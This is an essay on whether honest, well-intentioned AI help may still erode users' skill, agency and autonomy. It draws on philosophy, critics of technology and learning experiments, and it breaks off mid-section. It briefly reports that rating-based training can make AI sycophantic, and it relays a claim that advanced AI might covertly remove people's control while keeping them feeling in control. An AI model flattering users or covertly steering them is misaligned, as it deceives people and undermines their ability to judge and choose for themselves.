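# What Helpful AI May Cost Human Agency and Skill

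## Agency, autonomy and skill defined

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems hand over work they would otherwise do themselves, such as writing, calculating, looking things up and comparing options. Most worries about this practice involve bad help, such as false answers, or bad uses, such as fraud. Some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers also worry about good help. They ask whether correct, honest and well-meant help may still leave a person less able to act, judge or choose, and whether the help is worth that loss.

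Helen is an imaginary solicitor in a small firm. At work, an AI system reads incoming contracts, finds the clauses that could hurt her clients and drafts the replies. At home, it plans the week's meals, completes her tax return, takes her fourteen-year-old son through his algebra homework and writes a difficult message to her brother about who will look after their mother. Helen has nothing to complain about, since the contracts are sound, the tax return is right, the homework goes in on time and her brother answers kindly.

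She could still lose something. After some years she may no longer be able to read a contract closely on her own. Her son may never learn to solve an equation. Her view of what she owes her mother may have drifted towards the one the drafts usually express. She may have arranged her life around a service whose price and terms other people set. Any of these could happen without the others, so they need separate names.

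### What the inquiry assumes

Helen's system is capable, meaning that it does its tasks well. It is truthful, so it doesn't tell her falsehoods or mislead her by omission. It is also well-intentioned, which for a machine need only mean that its actions match what its user intends, a property AI researchers call intent alignment. Nobody is using it against her. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) makes much the same assumptions in its simulations of people who take advice from an intent-aligned, truthful and non-coercive system.

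No system on sale fully meets this description. For instance, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge* that training on human ratings can encourage sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery that sacrifices accuracy. The idealisation is still useful because it separates losses caused by a system's faults from losses that occur even when it works as intended. If Helen loses something only because her system errs or flatters her, better engineering is the remedy. If she loses it while the system works as intended, a more accurate one will not restore what she lost and may well tempt her to rely on it more. The idealisation also means that evidence from real systems needs careful reading, since some of the harm they cause may come from faults that Helen's system does not have.

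### Skill and agency

A skill is a learned ability to do a task well, kept up by practice. The simplest test is unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI.

Agency is the power to choose among worthwhile goals and bring them about, now and later. The idea owes most to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Alkire (2008) explains in *Concepts and Measures of Agency* that Sen sees agency as a person's ability to act on behalf of what she values and has reason to value. Having a right is not enough if a person lacks the means to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and cannot get there. The person must also be free to choose. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) imagines a young woman, Natasha,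 whose guardians order her to go out on an evening when she would have gone out anyway. The order still violates her freedom. The words "and later" in the definition come from Mitelut and colleagues, who treat the future availability of valuable goals as central to agency and define the idea formally.

People can easily lose a skill without losing much agency, and the reverse. In a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, Sharma and colleagues mention a person who gains satellite navigation but loses the ability to navigate by the stars. This traveller has lost a skill but hardly any agency. If anything, her agency has grown, since she can now find her way under cloud, and steering was only a means of arriving. There is still some loss, because she now depends on satellites she does not control, and because for a few people steering by the stars is itself the goal. Conversely, a violinist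 who goes to prison keeps her technique, at least for a while, but loses most of her power to use it.

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers a person only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what they value, or acting on those values. This rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance. Helen can probably do without long division, but close reading is different because she would also use it to check the system's reading of a contract, or to notice a clause that matters to her client and hardly anyone else.

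Helen risks deskilling, which means losing a skill through disuse. Her son risks never acquiring the skill, because the AI does the work that would have taught him. Most people who travel by satellite navigation have likewise not been deskilled, because they never learnt to navigate by the stars. Helen can remember what she used to be able to do, whereas her son may not know that anything is missing. The two cases also need different research methods. A researcher can compare Helen's unaided performance before and after she began using the AI, but must compare her son with similar children who learnt without it.

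### Acting through others

On Sen's account, Helen can keep her agency even when something else acts for her. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, illustrates this with the post. Helen can send letters great distances without controlling, or wanting to control, which van collects them and which airport they pass through. A thousand extra routing decisions would leave her with less of what she values, including what Sen calls "the option of leading a peaceful and unbothered life".

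Effective freedom is Sen's term for the power to get what one wants through the actions of others. In Keleher's reading, it has three conditions: the person's objective comes about, those in control act in line with what she would have chosen, and they do so because she would have chosen it. If Bailey bakes Alex a chocolate cake because Alex would choose one, Alex's effective freedom grows. If Bailey meant to bake something else and picked up the wrong packet, Alex gets the same cake but gains no effective freedom. An intent-aligned AI satisfies these conditions almost by definition. On this account, much of what Helen delegates takes no agency from her, and some adds to her agency by freeing her for other things.

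Pettit (2001) reports the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection that Sen asks people to do too much for themselves. Cohen charges Sen with an "athletic" image of the person, in which people fare well only through their own active choice and never because somebody looks after them. Pettit thinks the charge would be damaging if it were accurate. The idea of effective freedom partly answers it.

However, effective freedom lasts only as long as the arrangement that supports it. Keleher also describes a woman who has a good house, plenty to eat and nice clothes, but no control over these resources. She isn't allowed to decide how to dress or whom to invite, and she may lose access to everything when her husband dies. Helen is far better placed, since her system does as she asks. But her future ability to get things done depends partly on whether other people keep supplying the system on terms she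 can accept, and on whether she could manage if they stopped. Her agency can therefore decline unnoticed even on a day when every request succeeds, because agency includes what she will be able to do later.

### Whose values

Autonomy means living by one's own beliefs, values and decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom in a way that also applies to agency. Freedom concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. Philosophers usually require that the person be competent, which includes rational thought and self-control, and that her motives be authentically her own.

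A person can have plenty of agency and little autonomy, or the reverse. A man who takes on all his father's ambitions, and has never been able to question them, may still plan well and achieve them brilliantly. He has agency but little autonomy, because he absorbed his values from someone else. A dissident in a cell who holds convictions she has examined for herself has autonomy but little agency, because she can do very little to act on them.

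But people acquire most of their knowledge, skills and goals through social learning, as Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI*, so an outside origin cannot by itself prevent a value from being a person's own. Philosophers disagree about what does. Harry Frankfurt's influential answer is that a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, she wants it to move her. However, whatever shaped the desire may also have shaped the reflection, and any further reflection to check the first would itself need checking. Other philosophers look to the person's history, or to her continuing ability to reconsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes someone whose upbringing took away her ability to question her own attitudes, and who is in effect governed by her "programmers". For practical purposes, the ability to reconsider seems the most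 useful test. What Helen took from her parents, her friends or her AI system is her own if she can still examine it and give it up.

A person can defer to someone else and still be autonomous. A patient who takes the tablets her doctor prescribes without understanding the pharmacology still governs herself, because she has made her own judgement that she should follow the advice. Some philosophers are stricter and deny autonomy to anyone who lives under another's command, even if she freely chose to. The usual objection is that this reserves autonomy for approved ways of life, so a nun who thought hard before taking a vow of obedience would not count as autonomous.

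Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions go against those values. In their view, deference that leads to none of these is harmless. A truthful system mostly removes the danger of false beliefs, so the main remaining concern is whether a person's judgements and actions reflect her values. A doctor knows what a treatment does, but the patient should decide whether another year of life is worth the side effects. Similarly, Helen gives up nothing of her own when she asks which care homes have good inspection records. But if she asks what she owes her mother and adopts the answer without reflection, she has let the system make a value judgement for her, even if the answer is wise. The conclusion is still her own if she argues with the answer and thinks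 it over before agreeing.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Research on the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions, gives reason to doubt that Helen would notice any serious loss. In the best-supported account, as Mitelut and colleagues summarise it, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares that prediction with what the senses then register. When the two match, the person feels in control. In another account, from the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, people consciously compare the outcome with what they meant to happen.

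Neither comparison depends on where the intention came from. Helen knows at once when someone else lifts her arm, but if someone has shaped what she wants, the actions that follow feel entirely like her own. A system that reliably delivers what she asks for would therefore keep that feeling strong, even if the range of things she thinks of asking for had changed. The feeling can also be wrongly absent, as when people with schizophrenia do not recognise their own thoughts as theirs.

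Mitelut and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion, that advanced AI systems will probably learn to take away people's control while leaving them feeling in control. The neuroscience supports this only weakly, because much of it concerns movements and simple choices on a scale of about a second, which are very different from choosing a career or forming a moral conviction. The more modest point still holds, that users' survey reports of feeling in control are weak evidence that they are.

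### Welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three groups, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. On hedonist theories, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain; on desire theories, it is getting what one wants; and on objective list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. To a hedonist, Helen's loss of skill matters only if it makes someone's life less pleasant. An objective list may include accomplishment, or autonomy itself, in which case the loss counts directly.

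Agency and well-being are separate measures. Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treat them as two perspectives on a person, neither of which contains the other. Alkire gives the example of a volunteer who works late into the evening at a homeless shelter. She advances a goal she cares about but goes home tired and anxious, so she furthers her agency goals while her well-being suffers. In Keleher's opposite example, Alex wants chocolate cake, but Bailey guesses wrong and gives him tiramisu, which he enjoys just as much. Alex is better off, but not because he had the power to get what he chose. An AI system that pleases a user with things she did not choose would benefit her in the same way.

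### Why reliance is normal

Relying on a tool is not suspicious in itself. Psychologists call what Helen does all day cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do part of one's remembering, reasoning or deciding. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it more narrowly, as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less of the mind. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Shopping lists and maps help in the same way. Attention and memory are limited, so a person who refused all such help would get very little done and would be no freer. If Chai and Railton are right about how little anyone learns alone, people rely on each other even more deeply than on tools.

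Whether offloading a task harms a person's agency or skill depends on which parts of it the tool takes over. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user still decides what to calculate and what to make of the answer. Helen's system can make those decisions too, both in her work and in her family life, and it may replace the practice that would have taught her son. This is a reason to look closely at help from AI, though not proof that anything has gone wrong.

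Do researchers find the loss when they measure what people can do and how they decide after using such systems? If so, does it matter to someone whose needs the system keeps meeting? And if it matters, do the benefits to her outweigh it?

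## The argument that every gain has a hidden price

Some writers would answer these questions without measuring anything. They hold that every gain from a technology brings a loss, which people seldom notice when they take the gain. If they are right, Helen must be losing something by accepting such good help. Versions of this no-free-lunch argument are far older than computers, and its defenders disagree about how large the loss is and why it occurs.

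### From Plato to Postman

The earliest famous version of this argument concerns writing. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the god Theuth, who shows his inventions to the Egyptian king Thamus and recommends writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus expects the reverse, because he thinks people who can look things up will stop exercising their memories, and pupils who read widely without a teacher will seem wise while knowing little. He also thinks Theuth is a poor judge of writing, because inventors are fond of what they invent. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer questions and only repeats the same words. Helen's system can answer questions, but Thamus's warnings about weaker memory and the mere appearance of wisdom fit it closely.

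Emerson stated this argument as a general rule in his 1841 essay *Self-Reliance*: "For every thing that is given, something is taken." He claimed that a man who rides in a coach loses the use of his feet, that the owner of a fine Geneva watch cannot tell the hour by the sun, and that notebooks weaken the memory. He thought such losses cancelled the gains, so that society, like someone on a treadmill, never advances. Some of his evidence is worthless, such as a travellers' tale that a "savage" struck with an axe will heal in a day or two, while the same blow would kill a white man. The coach is a better example, because muscles do weaken when people stop using them.

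The phrase "There Is No Such Thing as a Free Lunch" reached this debate from economics by way of ecology. Commoner (1971), in *The Closing Circle*, made it the last of his four laws of ecology, taking it from a joke about a ruler who orders his advisers to reduce all of economics to one sentence. Unlike Emerson, Commoner gave a reason why every gain must bring a loss. The world's ecosystem is a connected whole and matter does not vanish, so people must eventually replace whatever they take out, and can only delay doing so. When someone throws away a battery containing mercury, the mercury goes up an incinerator chimney, comes down in the rain, and may end up in fish and the people who eat them.

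The French social theorist Jacques Ellul extended the claim to the whole of modern life in *The Technological Bluff*, a book of the 1980s. He argued that machines spare factory workers' muscles but wear out their nerves by requiring speed and constant attention. Trucks in the Sahara replaced the caravans that had been a main source of wealth for the Tuareg. Unlike Emerson, Ellul denied that each advance destroys exactly as much as it creates. He doubted that anyone could calculate the balance, since the gain and the loss are usually of different kinds.

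The American media critic Neil Postman gave the argument its best-known modern form. He begins *Technopoly* (1992) with King Thamus, whom he criticises for seeing the burden of writing but not its benefits. In a 1998 talk in Denver, *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, he called all technological change a Faustian bargain and added that "the greater the technology, the greater the price." One of his examples, close to Helen's case, was medical technology, which he believed had done much to reduce doctors' skill at diagnosis. But he also allowed that an advantage "may well be worth the cost", so even if he is right about everything, Helen might still do well to keep her system.

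### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the argument in full, and most of them wrote before the kind of AI that Helen uses existed. Put together and applied to AI, their claims come to something like this:

Premise 1: Every powerful technology displaces something of value.

Premise 2: The loss is partly hidden when people adopt the technology.

Premise 3: The loss grows with the benefit.

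Premise 4: The good intentions of an AI system do not exempt it.

Conclusion: A very helpful and well-intentioned AI system will cost its users something large that they cannot yet see.

How much this argument proves depends on how strong a claim its supporters are making. They may mean only that every gain has an opportunity cost, the economists' term for whatever a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. They may be proposing a universal law that every gain brings a loss. They may be making the more modest claim that gains tend to bring losses wherever a known mechanism connects the two. Or they may be recommending that people look for a loss, as a precaution, before they adopt anything powerful. Postman words his claim as a law, although his examples could at most establish a tendency.

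### What technologies displace

If premise 1 is a point about opportunity cost, it is true but weak. When Helen's system saves her an hour of reading contracts, she gives up whatever the reading would have done for her, which may be a great deal or next to nothing. The same point counts against refusing the system, because she would then give up the free hour.

Vaccination is hard to reconcile with the claim that every gain has a hidden downside. Smallpox killed a large share of the people who caught it, and by 1980 vaccination had eradicated it. The vaccine had downsides, including a very small number of fatal reactions, but doctors knew about them, and they were tiny compared with the benefit. A vaccine also trains the immune system rather than replacing it, so the vaccinated person can then resist the disease without further help.

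A determined defender of the law could still point out that countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination once the disease had gone, so most younger people would have no protection if it came back. Ellul claimed that longer life itself has a "double price". One part was population growth. He calculated that a population could grow almost tenfold in fifty years if countries raised more and more children to support their old people. In fact, birth rates fell in nearly every country where children stopped dying young. The other part was frailty, because medicine keeps alive many infants who will always have poor health. But their poor health is hardly a price of medicine, since they would otherwise have died.

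Sigmund Freud took a similarly gloomy view in a passage that Postman quotes in *Technopoly*. He asked what use it was to save infants if parents then had to have fewer of them, and what good a long life was if it was miserable. Postman, though suspicious of technology, replied that life had always been hard and that hygiene had made it longer and more agreeable.

If even the smallest and most far-fetched downsides count, no example could refute the law, but then it amounts to no more than the point about opportunity cost. If the downside has to be substantial, vaccination is a counterexample, because it brings a gain without one.

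In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr described technological progress as a free lunch, because it raises output by much more than the effort and expense put into it. The economists' saying that there is no free lunch is true when people already use their resources as well as they know how, since they must then give up some of one thing to get more of another. But an invention adds to what they know. A farmer who learns a better way to rotate crops may harvest more grain from the same field with the same work.

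Ellul would object that Mokyr's accounts leave out things that nobody sells, such as the beauty of a city or the calm of a working day. The objection is fair, and output figures cannot show that progress came without any loss. But Ellul still needs evidence of the loss in each case, and the saying that there is no such thing as a free lunch is not evidence.

Premise 1 is true of some very important technologies, though not of all. Crawford (2020), a writer on the history of technology who broadly favors progress, describes what happened to weavers when factories replaced work at home. A home weaver used his own loom and kept his own hours. Factories were far more productive, but their workers lost that control over their day, mostly for good. Crawford adds that we can't assume weavers preferred factory work just because they took it, since they could not compete with the power loom. They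 lost agency in the sense that matters for AI, to a technology that did its job well.

### Hidden losses

Premise 2 has better support. Commoner wrote in 1969 that people had adopted the technologies behind the environmental failures of his time "before the ultimate hazards were known", in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History. Ellul explains why this keeps happening. People usually compare a gain only with losses of the same kind, so they miss losses of other kinds. They also forget to count what has disappeared. Estimates of cloth use, for instance, include the wool and cotton people now buy but leave out the linen and hemp they have given up. And losses often come through many small changes, none dramatic enough to attract attention.

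All of this fits Helen's case. Her firm's accounts show the hours she saves, but her weaker grasp of contracts goes unnoticed until she has to work without the system.

However, some losses were obvious almost from the start. Crawford mentions that coal smoke already had people comparing London to hell in 1659. In Plato's story, Thamus sees the loss that writing would bring but misses the benefit, which turned out to be enormous. If people can overlook benefits as easily as losses, their ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worse outcome.

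A supporter of the premise can reply that people know more about a technology's benefits than about its drawbacks. They adopt it for the benefits, which its sellers advertise, whereas entrepreneurs, as Postman says, know that it is bad business to reveal the drawbacks. This reply seems right, but it only makes it likely that Helen knows more about what her system gives her than about what it takes away, not that it takes away a lot.

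The premise is also weak because a hidden loss is very hard to disprove, and examples can't fix that. If researchers look for harm from AI and find none, a believer can always answer that the harm is still hidden. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to say in advance which ability people will lose, who will lose it, and roughly how soon.

### Whether the price grows with the benefit

Postman's rule that greater benefits bring greater harms is the boldest and least supported part of the argument. In his talk he supports it only with examples, such as the car and the printing press, in which both the benefit and the harm were large. Counterexamples are easy to find. Lead in petrol had the modest benefit of making engines run more smoothly, but it poisoned people for decades, while vaccination has done a great deal of good and little harm.

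The harm that comes with a gain can also shrink while the benefit grows. Crawford points out that in the nineteenth century people died at clearly higher rates in cities than in the countryside, because crowding and filth spread disease. Clean water and sewers then removed much of the danger, while city life kept its advantages. Cleaner fuels and electricity gave people heat and power with less soot. In both cases, engineers treated the harm as a problem and largely solved it.

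But premise 3 does hold where the same thing causes both the benefit and the loss. Helen saves time because the system reads contracts for her, and she loses practice for the same reason. The more reliable the system becomes, the fewer contracts she needs to read herself. If it made a mistake on every other page, she would keep her skill. Similarly, the more comfortable and convenient Emerson's coach is, the less its owner walks.

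Even here, the loss eventually stops keeping pace with the benefit. Once Helen can no longer read a contract unaided, she cannot lose that skill again when the system improves, though the system may become more useful to her and may spread to other tasks. But the harm she would suffer if she had to do without it keeps growing, because she would lose an excellent service and have nothing to fall back on.

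### Good intentions

Premise 4 is the easiest to defend, because a loss that comes from lack of practice will come equally from help that is honest and well meant. People who ride in a coach instead of walking lose muscle whether or not the coachman is kind. Postman makes the same point about Thamus, who worries that people will write, not about what they will write. He also argues that the businessmen who ran American television turned politics into entertainment without meaning to, because they only wanted to make money.

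A horse-drawn coach cannot respond to its owner's wish for stronger legs, but an AI system can respond to a similar wish. Helen can tell her system that she wants to remain a good reader of contracts. It could then let her read every fifth contract first and compare her notes with its own. An intent-aligned system would do this, because keeping her skill is part of what she intends.

This possibility weakens the premise but does not refute it. Helen has to realise that she is losing something before she can ask the system to help her keep it, and if premise 2 is even partly right, she may not realise in time. Practising would also use up some of the time the system saves her. So a well-intentioned system can reduce the loss for a user who wants it to, but not merely by carrying out each task as she asks.

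### The no free lunch theorems

Some readers may know of a mathematical result with the same name. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), the researchers David Wolpert and William Macready considered problems in which a computer has to find a good option among a finite number of options. Each problem is a function f that assigns a score to every option. A search algorithm tries the options one at a time, without repeating any. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

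Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where m is the number of options tried, d is the list of scores found, P is the probability of getting that list, and the sum runs over every possible function f. In other words, no algorithm is better than any other when one averages over all possible problems and gives each the same weight.

For example, if two boxes can each hold a prize or be empty, there are four possible arrangements. One algorithm opens the left box first and another opens the right box first. Each finds a prize at the first attempt in two of the four arrangements, so on average they are equally good. But if people nearly always put prizes on the left, the first algorithm is better, and its owner gives up nothing by using it.

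Real problems are like the second situation. Most of the functions in the average have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them, but contracts and algebra exercises are full of patterns. An algorithm that uses these patterns can beat another on every problem people face and do worse only on problems nobody has. The theorems also compare algorithms only with one another and don't include a user, so they don't support the idea that Helen gives up some of her own ability in return for her system's.

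### Lessons from human enhancement

A better reason to expect hidden prices comes from biology. Commoner defended another of his laws, "Nature Knows Best", by imagining someone who opens the back of a watch, closes his eyes and pokes a pencil into the works. He will almost certainly damage the watch, because generations of watchmakers have already tried other arrangements and thrown out the bad ones. Living things have been through two or three billion years of similar trials, so a random change to one is likely to make it worse. The comparison doesn't rule out deliberate improvement, since a watchmaker can repair a watch.

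Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned this thought into a test for human enhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or devices to raise people's abilities above the normal level. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), they ask why evolution has not already produced the proposed enhancement. There are three kinds of good answer: an old trade-off may no longer matter in the conditions people now live in, people may want something other than the reproductive success that evolution selects for, or evolution may have had no way of reaching the improvement. If none of these applies, the enhancement probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

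In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) had already given examples of trade-offs that have changed. A larger brain uses more energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but is a trivial one in a rich country today. The width of the birth canal used to limit the size of babies' heads, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section.

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig gave more weight to the trade-offs that remain. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), they argued that many mental abilities work best at a moderate level. A stimulant may sharpen the attention of someone who concentrates poorly, yet do nothing for someone who already concentrates well, or even worsen that person's performance. An extraordinary memory for detail can also make it harder to see what different cases have in common.

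This argument applies only partly to AI. Helen's system works outside her brain and leaves it unchanged, so she does not automatically face the trade-offs that come with a drug. Evolution has not optimised the share of contracts a solicitor reads for herself either. But a tool is likely to do hidden harm when it interferes with a process that already works well and that people do not fully understand, and learning is such a process. A child's struggle with an equation may be how the child learns to solve the next one, even though it looks like wasted time. A tool that removes the struggle is rather like the pencil in the watch. Helen's tax return is not part of such a process unless she hopes to become an accountant, so she can probably hand it over with little risk.

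This version of the argument describes a tendency with a known mechanism, and it is much stronger than the supposed law. Researchers can also test its predictions by experiment.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Some people may expect every gain to have a hidden drawback only because they dislike change. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of arguments against political and social reform and found three patterns. Opponents said that a reform would have the opposite of its intended effect (he called this perversity), have no real effect (futility), or endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy). Opponents of giving more people the vote, for example, warned that democracy would destroy liberty.

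All three patterns occur in the history of the no-free-lunch argument. Thamus expects an aid to memory to cause forgetfulness, and Emerson describes society as walking on a treadmill. Postman argues from jeopardy when he says that printing gave the West prose but turned poetry into an exotic taste for an elite. This does not prove them wrong, since reforms and inventions sometimes do endanger earlier achievements. But people can make such warnings about almost anything new, so a warning without specific evidence deserves little weight.

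Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect this prejudice, which psychologists call status quo bias. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service of the other group. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose their own service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. The two groups' needs probably didn't differ enough to explain these choices.

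Under this test, anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall should ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If so, they have to explain why the present level is better than those slightly above or below it. Few possible levels can have this property, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one did. Without an explanation, they have reason to suspect that they favour the present level only because it is the present one.

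If the quantity is the amount of mental work that people hand over to machines, the question is whether Helen would be better off if she also gave up her calculator and her searchable law reports. A critic of AI who says yes passes the test, as Emerson surely would have. Bostrom and Ord concede that the philosopher Michael Sandel may also pass it on genetic enhancement, which he opposes, because he seems to think that parents already have too much control over what their children are like. A critic who says no must explain why the ideal amount of help is the amount people had just before AI arrived.

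Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations such a critic might give. Evolution may have already brought us to the best level; the difficulties of moving to a new level may outweigh the benefits; the move may be too risky; or the benefits may go only to people who do not yet exist, or who would change so much that they became different people. For AI, risk seems the most serious of the four, because lost skills may be hard to recover. Bostrom and Ord reply that unknown consequences can be good as well as bad. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen music or humour, and might have voted against the change.

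The test has limits. Bostrom and Ord, who devised it, acknowledge that it gives a less definite answer when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a best one. A system that can do nearly all of Helen's reading is such a change. The test also requires a single quantity that can go up or down, and help from AI is not really a single quantity, since an hour of help with a tax return and an hour of help with algebra homework may have quite different effects. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they missed one way of answering it.

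A second version, the double reversal test, is meant to address worries about risk and the disruption caused by change. In its thought experiment, a chemical in the water supply slightly damages everyone's intelligence, and doctors make up the loss with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the chemical disappears and intelligence begins to rise above its old level. Nobody would want to put the chemical back to stop the rise. If that is right, Bostrom and Ord argue, the therapy would have been worth having even if the chemical had never been there.

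This works much less well for AI. Suppose instead that an illness weakens Helen's concentration, she relies on her system to get through her contracts, and she then recovers. Unlike the gene therapy, the system wears away the ability it replaces, so she might sensibly go back to reading some of the contracts herself, even though it takes longer.

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) defends some preferences for the status quo. Nebel draws on G. A. Cohen, who held that people have a reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even if they could replace them with something as good or better. Nebel illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. The new children, however wonderful, do not make it all right that the first ones died. Nebel counts practices and traditions among the things people may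 have reason to preserve, and the careful reading of legal texts might well be one of them.

Nebel admits that this is only a partial defence, because other reasons can outweigh the reason to preserve. The defence also applies better to Helen, who already has a valuable skill, than to her son, who cannot preserve an ability he has never had. Cohen's principle gives him at most a reason to help keep a tradition alive, and at fourteen he may not find that a compelling reason to do his algebra.

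### A rule of caution

The argument can serve as a rule of caution even if its premises have exceptions. Postman advises people to ask what a new technology will undo, because they ask this much less often than what it will do. Crawford thinks critics of technology also have to answer questions, such as what people gained, what the realistic alternatives were, and whether anyone can solve the new problem. Doctors, for example, give chemotherapy patients another drug for the nausea it causes, rather than treating the nausea as an argument against chemotherapy in general.

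Caution has drawbacks too. If Helen refused to use her system until someone had proved it harmless, she could lose years of free evenings and might make more mistakes in her clients' contracts. It would be more sensible for her to consider each task separately, and to worry most where the help could plausibly do damage that would be hard to notice. She should look first at her son's homework, which raises both concerns.

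## What help from AI does to people who are learning

Suppose Helen's son has twenty equations to solve by Thursday. If he solves them himself, he hands in a page of answers and gets a little better at solving equations. His teacher cares about that improvement but can only mark the answers. This used to work reasonably well because, apart from copying a friend, he had no easy way to get the answers without doing the work. Now an AI system can produce them for him without his getting any better at solving equations.

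Economists call this joint production, because one effort yields two outputs. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, build a small model of it, in which a student has to learn about a topic and write an essay on it. The student divides effort between research (r), meaning reading and searching, and writing (w). Both add to the student's knowledge, K. The quality of the essay, Q, depends on the writing and on what the student knows. In symbols, the student chooses r and w to maximise

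aK(r, w) + bQ(w, K) − C(r, w),

where a and b are how much the student cares about knowledge and about the essay, and C is the cost of the effort.

AI can help this student by tutoring or by writing the essay. If it explains the reading as a tutor, each bit of research yields more knowledge, so the student does more research and learns more. If it writes the essay, Q is fixed regardless of the student's work, and the only reason left to make an effort is interest in the subject. The student writes less and also reads less, because reading no longer improves the essay. Students delegate once the AI's essay is good enough compared with their own, and the more they value knowledge, the better that essay has to be before they delegate.

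So the model allows AI to help learners or to harm them. Experiments have to settle which effect is larger, and for whom.

### Practice with the answers to hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, conducted in the autumn of 2023 with nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school. The researchers split the students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4. Another had the same model, instructed to give hints but not answers. The rest had only their usual materials, such as textbooks. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

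During practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than students without AI, and students with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher. All three groups then sat an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that the tutor group did no better than the students who had practised without AI.

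The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial cannot show whether the gap lasted. GPT-4 also made mistakes in mathematics, which may have caused some of the harm. Helen's system does not make such mistakes, so her son would not be harmed in that way.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, largely removed this second doubt by giving the AI the answers. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some people practised alone, while others could use GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, in a sidebar. For the fractions, the researchers gave the model each problem and its solution in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" immediately got the correct answer. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone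 three more problems to do alone, with a button to skip any they didn't want to try.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who could barely do fractions could reach three by asking the AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to leave out based on a short pretest that everyone took alone. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Six points is the better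 estimate for fractions, and it is still a lot for ten minutes of correct help.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had AI. Because people chose for themselves how to use the AI, this is weaker evidence than it looks that hints are safe and answers are not. The 12 per cent who said they had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the people who never had it, although both groups had practised alone. Those who ignored it were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with, even though the easy pretest did not show it. The people who asked for answers may likewise have done poorly partly because they were less keen or less able to begin with.

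### Learning from mistakes

A learner who works alone makes more mistakes and has to find out what went wrong. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) shows why this may matter. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

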